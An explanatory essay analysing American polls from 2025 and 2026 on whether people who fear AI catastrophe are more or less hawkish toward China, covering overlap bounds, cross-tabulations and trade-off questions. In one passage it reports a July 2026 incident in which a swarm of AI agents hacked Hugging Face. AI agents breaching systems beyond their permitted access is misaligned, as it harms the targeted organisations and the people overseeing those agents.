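# Whether people worried about AI catastrophe are more or less hawkish toward China

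## The question, and what counts as worry and as hawkishness

Most Americans worry that artificial intelligence (AI) will do serious harm, and most also think it is important for the United States to lead in developing it. Politicians often treat these two views as conflicting. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Donald Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development because he thinks China would gain an advantage, while leaders of some of the companies building the most advanced systems want a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. Pollsters measured both views repeatedly in 2026, but they seldom published figures showing whether the same people hold both, or whether fear of AI makes people more willing to accept restraint or more determined to compete.

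A foreign-policy hawk favours competing with a rival state, denying it technology or relying on military strength. A dove favours restraint, cooperation or a slower pace, even if that means losing some relative power. AI-risk worry is concern that AI will do serious harm of any kind, and catastrophic worry is the narrower belief that AI could destroy humanity or escape human control. Each of these four terms covers several attitudes, and much of the confusion about whether worried people are hawkish toward China comes from treating those attitudes as one.

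A Quinnipiac University poll in September 2026 found that 73% of American adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In the same poll, 69% thought it important to stay ahead of China, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), which adds that it is unclear how respondents rank competition with China against safety.

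Both numbers are toplines, meaning percentages of a whole sample that gave a particular answer to one question. Learning whether worried people care more or less about China than others do requires a cross-tabulation, a table that divides the sample by the answer on worry and compares the answers on China. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March 2026 release with almost the same title, cross-tabulated concern about AI with knowledge of it. Half of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. A similar table of worry about AI and views on China would address the question directly, but pollsters mostly divide their samples by party, age, sex and education.

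Anyone with the individual-level data, the file of each respondent's answers, can make the missing table. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, gives a result of this sort from a poll of 3,008 registered voters. Some 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, 6% named AI as one of their two top issues, and 25% held the first view without the second. So only about 2% of voters did both, which nobody could have worked out from the 27% and the 6%. (The title goes too far. A voter can care about extinction and still put two other issues above it.)

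Each of these percentages also has a margin of error. A sample's result will usually be within that margin of the result you would get by interviewing everybody. The margin is larger for smaller groups. In Quinnipiac's March poll, it was 3.3 points for all 1,397 adults and 4.3 points for the 800 who had jobs. A gap of a few points between worried and unworried people may therefore be due to chance.

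### Three expectations

Worry about AI may lead people to favour restraint, because the danger is shared. If a system escapes its makers' control, the harm could cross borders, and the country that built it first would gain nothing worthwhile. Someone who reasons this way sees China as facing the same danger, or at least sees little point in racing it. Stephanie Stewart, a Utah teacher whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, wanted the country to be "more human about it" instead of building AI because China does. If this is right, a cross-tabulation will show that worried people are less eager to lead than unworried people and more willing to slow down.

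The two attitudes may also be unrelated. People may take their views of China from trade, the news or their party, and their views of AI from work and the products they use. Worried and unworried respondents would then answer questions about China alike, within the margin of error. But the same result would appear if fear of AI pushed some people toward restraint and about as many toward rivalry, because the two effects would cancel out.

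The remaining expectation is that worried respondents will be more hawkish than the rest, because a dangerous technology seems worse in a rival's hands. On this view, the more a person fears AI, the more that person will want to keep it from China and stay ahead. Governments have reasoned this way. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) notes that former President Joe Biden stressed keeping AI technology from adversaries such as China so that they could not use it for cyberattacks or to strengthen their armed forces.

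A single survey could support two of these expectations, because the same person may want American companies to slow down and also want China cut off from advanced chips. That person would look dovish on one question and hawkish on the other. The result depends on which fear and which kind of hawkishness a pollster measures.

### What people fear when they fear AI

Quinnipiac's September poll helps separate different fears about AI. Its pollsters interviewed 1,202 adults nationwide from 24 to 27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. According to the release, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Another 14% were not so concerned, and 11% were not concerned at all.

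The wording "could potentially" lets people express concern about extinction even if they put its chance at one in a hundred. This probably explains much of the gap between Quinnipiac's 73% and the 27% of voters who told Jain's pollsters that extinction was likely. YouGov asked about technology in general and found 41% concerned that some technology would end the human race. None of these figures is the true level of catastrophic worry. In a cross-tabulation, the size of the "worried" group and how alarmed its members are would depend on which question the analyst used to define it.

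The survival question also leaves open how the harm would come about. An AI system might act against human wishes, or a person might use one to build a weapon. Quinnipiac asked respondents which concerned them more, and 52% said humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% said autonomous AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) doing the harm. That 19-point gap is far too wide to be chance. More than a third of Americans may still fear losing control of AI, because respondents had to pick their greater concern and many may have both. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, about another poll published that September, reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

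The distinction matters for views of China because misuse involves a culprit. For somebody who fears that people will use AI against other people, a hostile government is one obvious suspect. Americans already associate China with attacks of this kind. *Americans Want to Outperform China, Not Fight It* (Sagatelova and Guha, 2026) reports that cyberattacks and economic dependence were voters' top worries about the relationship with China in a May 2026 poll by the think tank Third Way. People in Third Way's focus groups talked about power grids, banks and wireless networks, and most expected any conflict with China to begin digitally. For them, more capable AI in Chinese hands would make an existing fear worse.

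People could lose control of AI without an enemy causing it. The incident that did most to raise the subject in 2026 involved two American companies. In July, a swarm of AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Claims Journal reports that this and similar breaches fed fears of a catastrophe. Beating China would not prevent such an accident, and rushing to do so might make one more likely. But someone who expects Chinese developers to be more careless could want to hold China back because they fear loss of control. Fear of losing control therefore leaves the choice between restraint and rivalry more open than fear of misuse does.

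People who fear misuse of AI don't necessarily have China in mind. The "humans" in Quinnipiac's question could be swindlers, terrorists, a company or the respondent's own government, so the 52% does not measure how many people fear Chinese AI. In the same poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

A third kind of worry, and for many people the nearest, is about everyday harms. In March, Quinnipiac found that 70% expected AI to reduce the number of job opportunities, although only 30% of employed people were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete. YouGov's respondents worried far more about technology's effects on misinformation (84%) and personal privacy (83%) than about the end of the human race. Such harms come from the ordinary use of AI, whoever built it, and give no clear reason to be either tough or gentle with China. Worrying about them can still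 affect people's answers about China. Voters in Third Way's poll put protecting jobs and supply chains among their most important aims in dealing with China, so someone anxious about work may resent both AI and Chinese competition.

People mix these fears. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver in Ortutay and Sanders' story, named job losses as his main concern but also talked about the killer robots of *The Terminator*. Some survey questions combine the fears too. In September 2025 the polling firm Bullfinch Group asked 2,000 adults whether AI could soon be used dangerously, such as for making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons "or blackmailing users". According to the firm's *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), 63% said yes. Some may have been thinking of a foreign weapons laboratory and others of a chatbot that threatens its user. If the 63% turned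 out to be more hawkish than everyone else, their answers would not show which fear was responsible.

### Four things called hawkish

Wanting the United States to lead in AI is the mildest attitude that gets called hawkish. In June 2026, Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults how important it was for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI, and 43% said extremely or very important, 34% somewhat, and 22% not too or not at all. The question didn't mention China, and a person may want American leadership for the sake of jobs or science without thinking about China. Many respondents would also see leading as catching up, since 36% told Pew that China was more advanced in AI, while 12% said the United States was and a third were unsure.

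Even when a question names China, the answers are weak evidence of hostility. The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC asked 2,140 adults in late September what the government's priorities on AI should be. Slightly under half called competing with China extremely or very important, and about eight in ten said the same of keeping AI under human control. The groups that worry more also seem to care less about competition. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans find the pace too fast, and that Republicans were more likely to stress competition with countries like China. But this compares the parties with each other, and within either party the more worried people might be keener to compete.

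A Third Way poll shows that people can want to outcompete China without wanting to fight it. The centre-left think tank and the firm Impact Research surveyed 1,000 registered voters from 1 to 7 May, with a margin of error of 3.1 points. More of them called China a competitor than an enemy, an ally or a trade partner, and 69% wanted the government to work with China where the two countries' interests align, instead of trying to stop it at every turn. Strengthening military alliances in Asia to stop China ranked near the bottom of their priorities, well below jobs and unfair trade.

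The 69% should be discounted somewhat, because "at every turn" makes the tougher option sound unreasonable and the memo is partly advice to Democratic politicians on how to talk about China. Sagatelova and Guha also say that the share has more than doubled in three years, but they compare it with people who said "something similar" in 2023, so part of the rise may come from a change in wording. The broader finding, that most voters want to do better than China and few put confrontation first, is more secure because it rests on several questions. The memo reports no question about AI, so it describes voters in general and cannot show whether those worried about AI catastrophe are more or less hawkish than the rest.

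Denying China technology is a more hawkish policy than trying to outpace it. Governments do this mainly through export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips, computing services or AI models to another country. A voter can want their country to lead through better research and still accept chip sales to Chinese firms. Support for controls doesn't necessarily show rivalry either, since a person may back them to keep China weak or only to keep a dangerous technology in fewer hands.

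Support for military AI depends on how it is used. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 51% opposed letting the military use AI to select targets and 36% supported it, while the public split 45% to 44% on surveillance for security purposes. Respondents born from 1997 to 2008 opposed target selection by 69% to 24%, while those born before 1946 supported it by 47% to 32%. People may oppose military AI because they distrust the technology, which would make them look dovish whatever they think of China. Researchers have also surveyed opinion on military AI in nine countries, which don't all have the same likely enemy.

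Refusing to slow down is the form of hawkishness that conflicts most directly with worry about AI, and it is much rarer than the wish to lead. In September, Quinnipiac gave respondents four options for American AI companies; 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and another 47% chose to slow down. Only 14% put staying at the forefront of AI innovation above safety, while 81% put safety first, as International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reports. Yet 69% of the same sample thought it important to stay ahead of China. The country therefore looks hawkish if hawkishness is measured by the wish to stay ahead, but dovish if it is measured by unwillingness to slow down. The prospect of losing ground seems to matter a good deal. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard,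 2026) reports that respondents to a Politico poll that September split over slowing down and perhaps falling behind, although 63% of them saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity.

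## What two separate poll results can say about the same people

If 73% of Americans worry that AI could threaten human survival, and 72% would be troubled to see China lead the world in AI, then many people must hold both views, because the other 27% are too few to account for all the hawks. This overlap doesn't show that fear of AI and hawkishness go together. The same percentages could come from a country in which worried people are much less hawkish than everyone else.

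### The smallest and largest possible overlap

If a share A of a sample is worried about AI catastrophe and a share B is hawkish toward China, the share who are both cannot be larger than the smaller of A and B. It also cannot be smaller than A + B − 100%, because any excess over 100% must be people counted twice. If A and B add up to less than 100%, the minimum is zero. Every value between these bounds is possible.

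The 73% is Quinnipiac University's figure from September 2026. The 72% comes from *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) by RAND, an American research organisation. In spring 2025, RAND asked people how concerned they would be if China became the world leader in AI, and 72% chose 6 or more on a scale from 0 to 10. The two polls interviewed different people more than a year apart, so treating them as one sample is only an illustration. If they were one sample, between 45% (73 + 72 − 100) and 72% of people would be in both groups.

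| | Both worried and hawkish | Hawkish among the worried | Hawkish among the rest | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest overlap | 45% | 62% | 100% | −38 points |
| No link | 53% | 72% | 72% | 0 |
| Largest overlap | 72% | 99% | 0% | +99 points |

In the top row, 45 of every 73 worried people (62%) are hawkish, as are all of the unworried 27%. In the bottom row, nearly all the worried are hawkish and none of the unworried are. No real pair of questions would divide people so cleanly, but all three expectations about worry and hawkishness fit well within these extremes. A rough guess at the overlap doesn't help much, because each extra point of overlap moves the gap by about five points. A guess within two points of the true overlap could still put the gap off by ten points.

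Most worried people are hawkish in every row. This follows from the two majorities alone, so it doesn't show whether worried people are more or less hawkish than everyone else.

A stricter definition of a hawk moves the range without narrowing it. In RAND's survey, 38% of respondents rated their concern 10 out of 10. If only they count as hawks, the worried could be anywhere from 85 points less hawkish than the rest to 52 points more. Using two questions from the same poll doesn't narrow the range either if only the totals are public. Quinnipiac's September poll also found that 69% thought it important to stay ahead of China, and the totals for the two questions allow a gap anywhere from −42 to +95 points.

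Researchers who simulate survey respondents have the same difficulty. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?*, point out that knowing how many people have credit-card debt and how many have a car loan does not reveal how many have both. For one pair of answers in old Pew surveys, the totals allowed an overlap between zero and 40.6%. The true figure was 28.0%, which they could find only because they had each respondent's answers.

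### What RAND found

RAND's survey is one of the better ones on AI rivalry with China. It covered 2,000 members of the American Life Panel, a standing group of about 11,000 adults. RAND recruits most members by random sampling and supplies computers and internet access to those who lack them, according to its *American Life Panel (ALP)*. *The RAND American Life Panel* (Pollard and Baird, 2017) explains that RAND also adjusts the results to match the national population.

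RAND also asked how important it was for the United States to be the world leader in developing and using AI. On a scale from 0 to 10, 37% chose 10 and 72% chose at least 6, the same share as on the question about China. Another 13% chose the midpoint and 6% chose zero. The same 2,000 people answered both questions, but as few as 44% of them could be in both 72% groups. Men rated American leadership as more important than women did, and ratings tended to rise with age. People with no more than a high school diploma gave lower ratings than others.

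RAND then compared people by how familiar they said they were with AI applications such as ChatGPT and self-driving cars, holding sex, education and age fixed. The more familiar they were, the more they cared about American leadership, but their concern about Chinese leadership hardly changed. RAND infers that many Americans value leadership for the opportunities AI offers, and that dislike of a Chinese lead comes from broader views of China "rather than fears about AI specifically".

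The second inference is weak. RAND did compare individuals, but by their familiarity with AI, and someone who knows AI well may or may not fear it. RAND reports no question about fear of AI itself, and another poll can't make up for that. In Quinnipiac's March survey, people who knew a great deal about AI were more often very concerned about it, and RAND's more knowledgeable respondents cared more about leading. These results don't show that concerned people care more about leading, because the knowledgeable people who are concerned may not be the ones who care about leading.

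RAND also asked only how people would feel about a Chinese lead, not what they would do to prevent one. RAND notes that the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek became the most downloaded app in both the Apple and Google stores after its release in January 2025.

### The AI Policy Institute's tables

The AI Policy Institute, a think tank concerned with the risks of advanced AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters online on 10 and 11 June 2026. Its *AI Crosstabs* (2026) has 82 pages of tables that break down the answers to every question by sex, party, race, education, 2024 vote and age. The tables do not provide the missing comparison because they do not break down answers by worry about AI.

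In one question, the institute asked voters to choose between speed and safety review. It told them that some leaders wanted the government to help American AI companies innovate quickly and "stay ahead of foreign competitors", while some officials saw serious national security risks in releasing the most advanced models without review. Voters preferred safety review by 69% to 19%, with 12% unsure.

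Someone hawkish toward China could easily have been among the 69% who chose safety review, since that option promised checks for cyberattacks, biological weapons and threats to critical infrastructure, and the question never mentioned China. In the same survey, 71% put keeping powerful AI from "America's enemies" and maintaining a strategic advantage ahead of giving developers freedom to innovate. From these totals alone, we can calculate that at least 40% of the voters (69 + 71 − 100) both preferred safety review to a focus on speed and wanted to preserve America's advantage over its enemies.

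The bounds are less useful for worry about AI. When the institute asked whether people were more excited about AI's growth or more concerned about its risks, 56% were somewhat or mostly concerned. In the same sample, 64% supported limits on sharing AI software and hardware with China, Russia and other adversaries. Between 20% and 56% of the sample must therefore be both concerned and in favor of the limits. Support for the limits could be anywhere from 64 points lower to 82 points higher among concerned voters than among the rest.

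A more alarming statement gives a firmer result, but not a more useful one. 84% of voters agreed that there was a serious risk of losing control of AI systems and that Congress should ensure somebody addressed it. Between 57% and 76% of those voters must support export controls, so a majority of people who accept the danger also want to deny AI to adversaries. But only 7% disagreed with the statement, which combines a fear with a demand that Congress act, and the totals show nothing about the export views of the people who didn't agree.

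### From groups to individuals

Because the results aren't broken down by worry, you might use party as a stand-in. Democrats in the institute's poll were more concerned about AI than Republicans (61% to 52%) and less supportive of export controls (61% to 72%). They also preferred safety review by a wider margin. So worried people seem to be less hawkish.

The age columns point the other way. Among voters aged 65 and over, 73% were concerned about AI and 73% supported export controls. Among those under 35, the figures were 41% and 49%. By the same reasoning, worried people are more hawkish. (The difference in concern between the parties is small enough to be chance. The difference between the age groups is not.)

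Neither conclusion follows, because both infer a difference between individuals from a difference between groups. Social scientists call this the ecological fallacy. *Irrationality in humans and creativity in AI* retells the classic case, sociologist W. S. Robinson's study of literacy in the United States. States with more foreign-born residents had higher literacy, yet foreign-born individuals were less likely to be literate. Immigrants tended to settle in states where existing residents were more literate.

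In the same way, the most worried people within each party may be the keenest on export controls. The party columns show how the parties differ, which a politician may want to know. They also limit how far the two views can overlap within each party. Among Republicans, for instance, at least 24% and at most 52% are both concerned about AI and in favour of export controls, a range that is consistent with almost any relationship between the two views.

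Calculating the bounds separately for Democrats, Republicans and everyone else, then averaging them, gives an overlap of 20% to 56%, the same range as for the whole sample. Averaging by party narrows the range only when the groups differ so much that, for example, worry is more common than hawkishness in one party and less common in another, and American parties are not that far apart on AI.

More demographic detail may not fix the method. *Categorical Data Fusion Using Auxiliary Information* (2015) describes a test on a publisher's survey of readers. The researchers split the sample in two, deleted reading hours from one half and e-reader ownership from the other, and kept sex, age, work status and income in both. Even with those four variables, the bounds on each combination of reading hours and e-reader ownership were 16 to 17 points wide. *Monotone Ecological Inference* (2025) notes that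 such bounds are often wide in practice and proposes narrowing them by assuming the direction of some of the associations in advance. That may be reasonable in other fields, but the direction of the association between worry about AI and hawkishness toward China is the very question in dispute.

### Making the missing table

Analysts who have each respondent's answers don't need to infer the overlap from separate results. They should first check that the pollster asked everyone about both AI and China, since pollsters sometimes give different questions to different halves of a sample.

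The next step is to decide who counts as worried and who counts as hawkish, preferably before looking at the results. It is defensible either to leave out people who answered "not sure" or to count them as unworried, but the two choices can give different results. Each respondent then falls into one of four cells: worried and hawkish, worried only, hawkish only, or neither.

Pollsters give every respondent a weight, so that groups the survey under-represents count for more. The analyst adds up the weights in each cell instead of counting respondents, then divides the total for worried hawks by the total for all worried people to get the hawkish share. The same calculation for everyone else gives a second share, and the gap is the difference between the two. The calculation is worth repeating with other cut-offs, and within each party and age group, because party or age could create or hide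 a link.

The percentage of people who hold both views depends on which group is used as the denominator. Suppose that 27% of a sample think extinction likely, as in the poll Jain described, that 72% are hawkish, and that 20% are both. Then 74% of the worried are hawkish, but only 28% of the hawks are worried. A newspaper could accurately report either that about three quarters of people who expect extinction are China hawks or that nearly three quarters of China hawks do not expect extinction. Neither figure shows a link between the two views, because 71% of the unworried are also hawkish, only three points lower than among the worried.

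### How large a gap has to be

A gap between two groups is less certain than either group's percentage, because both may be off. For a simple random sample, its margin of error is

1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

where p₁ and p₂ are the hawkish shares of the two groups, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in them, and 1.96 is the multiplier for the usual 95% level of confidence. If 1,000 respondents split 63 to 37 on worry, as in the Politico poll, and about half of each group is hawkish, the margin on the gap is 6.4 points.

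Weighting increases the margin of error. A simple random sample of 1,007 people would have a margin of 3.1 points on a single percentage, but the AI Policy Institute reports 4.2, about 1.36 times as much. Its poll of 1,007 voters is therefore about as precise as a simple random sample of 545. Applying the same factor of 1.36 to the margin on the gap raises it from 6.4 points to 8.7.

If worried voters came out four points more hawkish in a poll like this, they could actually be anywhere from about five points less hawkish to 13 points more. A small gap in one ordinary poll would therefore be weak evidence that the two attitudes are unrelated. Reducing the margin of error to five points would take about 3,000 respondents. Comparisons within a party are even less precise. Among the institute's 339 Republicans, the margin would be about 15 points if they split in the same proportions.

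### Which pollsters release the raw answers

The most promising survey is Pew Research Center's from June 2026, in which 43% put a high value on American leadership in AI. In results released in August, 52% of the same sample were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew Research Center, 2026). The overlap between these two groups could be anywhere from zero to 43% of the sample. With the raw file, researchers could compare how many concerned and other respondents value American leadership, with a margin of error on the gap of a little under four points. More results may follow, since Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026) lists some of the survey's questions as awaiting release.

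The file may take time to appear. As of August 2026, Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Datasets*, the public list of its raw files, listed surveys only through February 2025. These include an August 2024 survey on AI and an April 2024 survey from the series Pew uses to ask about foreign countries. Both drew on the same panel, so an analyst who could match the people who took part in both could compare their views on AI with their views on foreign affairs four months earlier.

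RAND makes it easy to match a person's answers across surveys. According to its *Frequently asked questions*, anyone who registers can download the answers to individual surveys, except those under embargo, and each panel member keeps the same identifier from one survey to the next. The 2025 survey would answer the question if RAND, or a researcher using its panel, had also asked the same members how much they fear AI.

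The September poll by the Associated Press and NORC asked about both the pace of AI, which 64% found too fast, and competition with China. Labow's summary of the poll has a heading for public-use files, but no file was listed there when the results came out. "Too fast" is also a loose measure of worry about catastrophe, since a person may say it because of electricity bills or jobs. The AI Policy Institute asked better questions and has the responses, so its analysts could produce the table by adding one column to the 82 pages.

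## Whether worried people accept falling behind China

Because the table is missing, the best evidence comes from trade-off questions, in which pollsters make people choose between two aims, such as safety rules and a lead over China. American pollsters asked several of these in 2025 and 2026. Most people chose caution, by as much as nine to one, but they split more evenly when Politico's pollsters raised the possibility of falling behind. Articles on these polls mostly break the answers down by party, sex or age, so it is harder to tell what people worried about AI catastrophe chose.

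### The Politico poll

Politico's survey of more than 2,000 adults in September 2026 asked about both catastrophe and the race. Goddard quotes Politico's summary that 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, yet "they're split" on whether it is acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce that risk. "They" could refer to all the respondents or only the 63%. If it refers to the 63%, worried people disagree with one another about the race, but we don't know whether they differ from everyone else. It more likely refers to the whole sample, since pollsters normally report such a question for everybody. In that case, the worried could lean heavily either way. If half of all respondents accepted the risk of falling behind, anywhere from 21% to 79% of the worried could have done so.

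Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, gives more of the figures. About two thirds of respondents rated the chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity as "moderate" or higher, which is probably the same result as the 63%. The share was 70% among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% among Trump voters. About 17% of all respondents were almost certain that AI could wipe everyone out, a view roughly as common among Harris voters as among Trump voters. Another 22% saw a very small risk or none.

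The two groups of voters differed a little more over what to do. Overall, 48% agreed that AI was already advanced enough to justify pausing its development, as did 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters. Among Harris voters, 28% wanted to keep building powerful AI because of its potential benefits, compared with 40% of Trump voters.

Since 63% of adults saw a real possibility of destruction and only 48% backed a pause, at least 15% of adults, or nearly a quarter of the worried, saw that possibility without supporting a pause. By the same subtraction, this was true of at least 16% of Trump voters and 12% of Harris voters. So people who worry about catastrophe don't always favour restraint, or at least not as much as a pause.

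Worried people who did not support a pause may have had reasons other than rivalry with China. As Landymore describes the question, the choice was between pausing AI and continuing to build it for its benefits, with no mention of China. Some worried people may have thought a pause unworkable. Others may have wanted to slow AI development without pausing it, which most Americans preferred in the poll CBS News published the same month.

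The news that month may have made slowing down more popular. Landymore notes that a researcher had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, accusing it of gambling with people's lives. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called on the top American companies to cooperate in slowing development, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea. A slowdown proposed by the leading companies sounds less like giving up the race. Respondents still split when Politico's pollsters mentioned falling behind, which suggests that many people who take the risk of extinction seriously also take the risk of falling behind seriously.

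### Stricter rules and a slower China

*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports more willingness to fall behind, based on a Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters from 3 to 7 April 2026. A majority preferred stricter AI regulation even when the pollsters said this could mean losing the American lead to China. Republicans were more opposed to regulation than Democrats or independents, but even with that risk, more Republicans wanted it than opposed it.

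A year earlier, from 23 to 28 March 2025, the firm had surveyed 2,299 registered voters. Most preferred stricter rules at home even if this made American companies less competitive globally, and Swartz describes majority support across the parties. He calls the two results a consistent pattern. However, less competitive companies are a smaller loss than a Chinese lead, which could explain why he reports a majority among Republicans in 2025 but only more support than opposition in 2026. He gives no percentages for either question, so Republican support may have dropped only slightly or not at all.

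Most voters in the March 2025 survey also supported keeping America's lead and slowing China's AI development, again across party lines. So at least some of the people who accepted less competitive American companies must also have wanted to slow China down.

These people's aims can be compatible. If China slows down too, the United States can adopt strict rules without losing much relative power, and there is less dangerous AI in the world. But if China could not be slowed, they would have to drop one aim. Swartz concludes that most would choose safety. The April 2026 result gives this some support, but the pollsters said only that China might take the lead, and voters who doubted that could choose safety without expecting to give up much.

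### Careful or rapid development

*Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten registered voters favoured a careful approach to managing AI's potential risks to the United States, while two in ten preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. The question made caution easy to choose. The pollsters interviewed 1,001 voters from 12 to 15 December 2025, with a margin of error of 3 points. Majorities "across the board" chose the careful approach. Women, Democrats, liberals and voters under 30 were especially likely to choose it, while men, Republicans, conservatives and voters aged 65 and over were more inclined than others to prefer rapid advancement.

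Hardly anyone wants a careless approach to a powerful technology. People who chose a careful approach also didn't have to accept falling behind China, since they could expect careful American companies to win anyway.

Many voters who chose careful development weren't very worried about AI. In the same poll, 32% of voters were extremely concerned about AI, 31% were very concerned, and 37% were not very or not at all concerned (Fox News, 2025). The poll had no middle option such as "somewhat", so mildly concerned people had to pick a side. Only about 20% of voters chose rapid advancement. Even if all of them were unconcerned, that leaves 17% of voters, nearly half of the unconcerned, who chose careful development. A preference for careful development is therefore weak evidence that someone is worried about AI, let alone about a catastrophe.

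The pollster Gallup stated the trade-off more clearly in a survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with America's technological competitiveness. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that in 2025, 80% of adults wanted the government to keep safety and data-security rules for AI "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly". Only 9% wanted it to prioritise developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant reducing the rules, and 11% were unsure. Support for keeping the rules was 88% among Democrats and 79% among both Republicans and independents.

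Developing AI more slowly doesn't necessarily mean developing it more slowly than China. In the same survey, 85% agreed that countries were already competing for the most advanced AI, and 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. At least 59% of adults (80 + 79 − 100) therefore wanted both the rules and more advanced AI than other countries. Some of them may think the United States can have both.

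The 80% figure also predates the incidents and resignations of summer 2026. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) summarises a newer survey of 3,152 adults, from June 2026, in which trust in AI remained low and optimism about its effects on the economy and jobs declined. The summary has no new figure for the choice between rules and speed.

### Why the answers differ

On 15 and 16 September 2026, close to the time of Politico's poll, other pollsters asked 1,007 likely voters online whether safety or innovation was their higher priority for AI. *Trump and AI* (2026) reports that 76% chose safety, 12% chose innovation and 11% were not sure. Even Republicans preferred safety, by 73% to 18%. These voters didn't have to consider China or give anything up.

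| Source | Date of poll | China named? | Stated cost of caution | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swartz | March 2025 | No | Less competitive American companies | Majority for stricter rules |
| Vigers and Lall | 2025 | No | Slower development | 80% to 9% for rules |
| Balara | December 2025 | Yes | None | About 80% to 20% for care |
| Swartz | April 2026 | Yes | Possible loss of the lead | Majority for stricter rules |
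| Goddard | September 2026 | Unclear | Possibly falling behind | Split |
| *Trump and AI* | September 2026 | No | None | 76% to 12% for safety |

Mentioning China doesn't seem to be enough to divide people. Fox's poll mentioned it, and respondents still favored care by four to one. Opinion is more evenly split when respondents have to accept that their own country might lose ground. Even then, the Change Research and Politico results differ. This may be because "stricter rules" sounds milder than "slow down", as a regulated company can still move fast.

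This comparison is rough because some pollsters interviewed registered or likely voters and others interviewed all adults, and Fox's poll and Politico's were nine months apart. To isolate the effect of mentioning China, pollsters would have to randomly split one sample between wordings that do and don't mention it, or ask people the question before and after presenting the China argument.

None of these pollsters told people that the United States would certainly fall behind, so respondents had to guess how likely that was, and some will have thought there was no lead to lose. In Pew Research Center's June 2026 survey, Democrats put China ahead in AI by 43% to 9%, compared with 30% to 17% among Republicans. Part of the party gap on trade-off questions may therefore come from different beliefs about who is winning, since people who think China already leads give up nothing by agreeing to "cede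 the lead".

Sponsors affect the results mostly through the questions they choose. The *National Tracking Poll* (2025), from the technology industry association TechNet, surveyed 1,978 registered voters from 22 to 24 November, and 69% said they would be concerned if adversaries like China were winning the AI race. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked about harm, and half of the Americans in its survey thought advanced AI was very likely to cause significant harm to humanity without proper safeguards. The same person could easily give both answers, and neither result shows which concern people put first.

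Sponsorship explains less about the answers to the trade-off questions. Gallup found the large majority for rules in a survey it ran with a think tank devoted to competitiveness, which might have preferred a different answer. Fox hired a Democratic firm and a Republican firm to run its poll jointly. Groups that favour regulation also find large majorities for it. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), voters preferred mandatory standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%. The preference for rules is too broad to be a product of one sponsor's wording, but it is much less certain how much of it would remain after a real loss to China.

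### Dovishness or an order of priorities

Voters who would rather have strict rules than a lead over China may still care a great deal about staying ahead, and may dislike China as much as anyone. Their preference shows only that they rank safety above the lead, so they aren't necessarily doves.

The polls give this reply considerable support. Most of Gallup's respondents wanted the rules and wanted their country to have more advanced AI than other countries. In Change Research's 2025 survey, a majority favoured limiting China's progress. The Associated Press and NORC's September 2026 poll had respondents rate each government priority separately, so nobody had to choose between them. Ortutay and Sanders report that about eight in ten adults rated human control highly and just under half rated competing with China highly, so at least 30% rated control highly but not competition. But most of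 those who rated competition highly must also have rated control highly.

People also differ in how strongly they want the United States to lead in AI. In Gallup's poll, 79% called having more advanced AI "important". The total was similar on Pew Research Center's more detailed scale, but many people chose "somewhat", and only 22% of all adults called American leadership in AI extremely important. Someone who finds leadership somewhat important can give it up fairly easily if safety is at stake, which helps explain how about four fifths of Americans can want superior AI while four fifths put the rules before speed.

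When Republicans are less willing to slow down, it may be because the race matters more to them, not because they care less about control. In Pew's survey, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats called AI leadership extremely or very important, while Labow reports that similar shares of the two parties gave high priority to human control. The parties do disagree about the present pace. The share who find it too fast is 22 points higher among Democrats, a gap much larger than the margins of error in AP-NORC (2026), which are 4.3 points for Democrats and 4.7 for Republicans.

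Gallup's question is also hard to interpret because it covered rules for "AI safety and data security" together. A China hawk has good reason to want data security, which could keep Chinese spies out of American systems. Vigers and Lall note that the poll did not explore which rules people had in mind. Among their respondents, 42% wanted the United States to develop AI with a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries, 19% with a few close allies, and 14% independently. Someone could give the cautious answer to all of these questions and still want an alliance against China.

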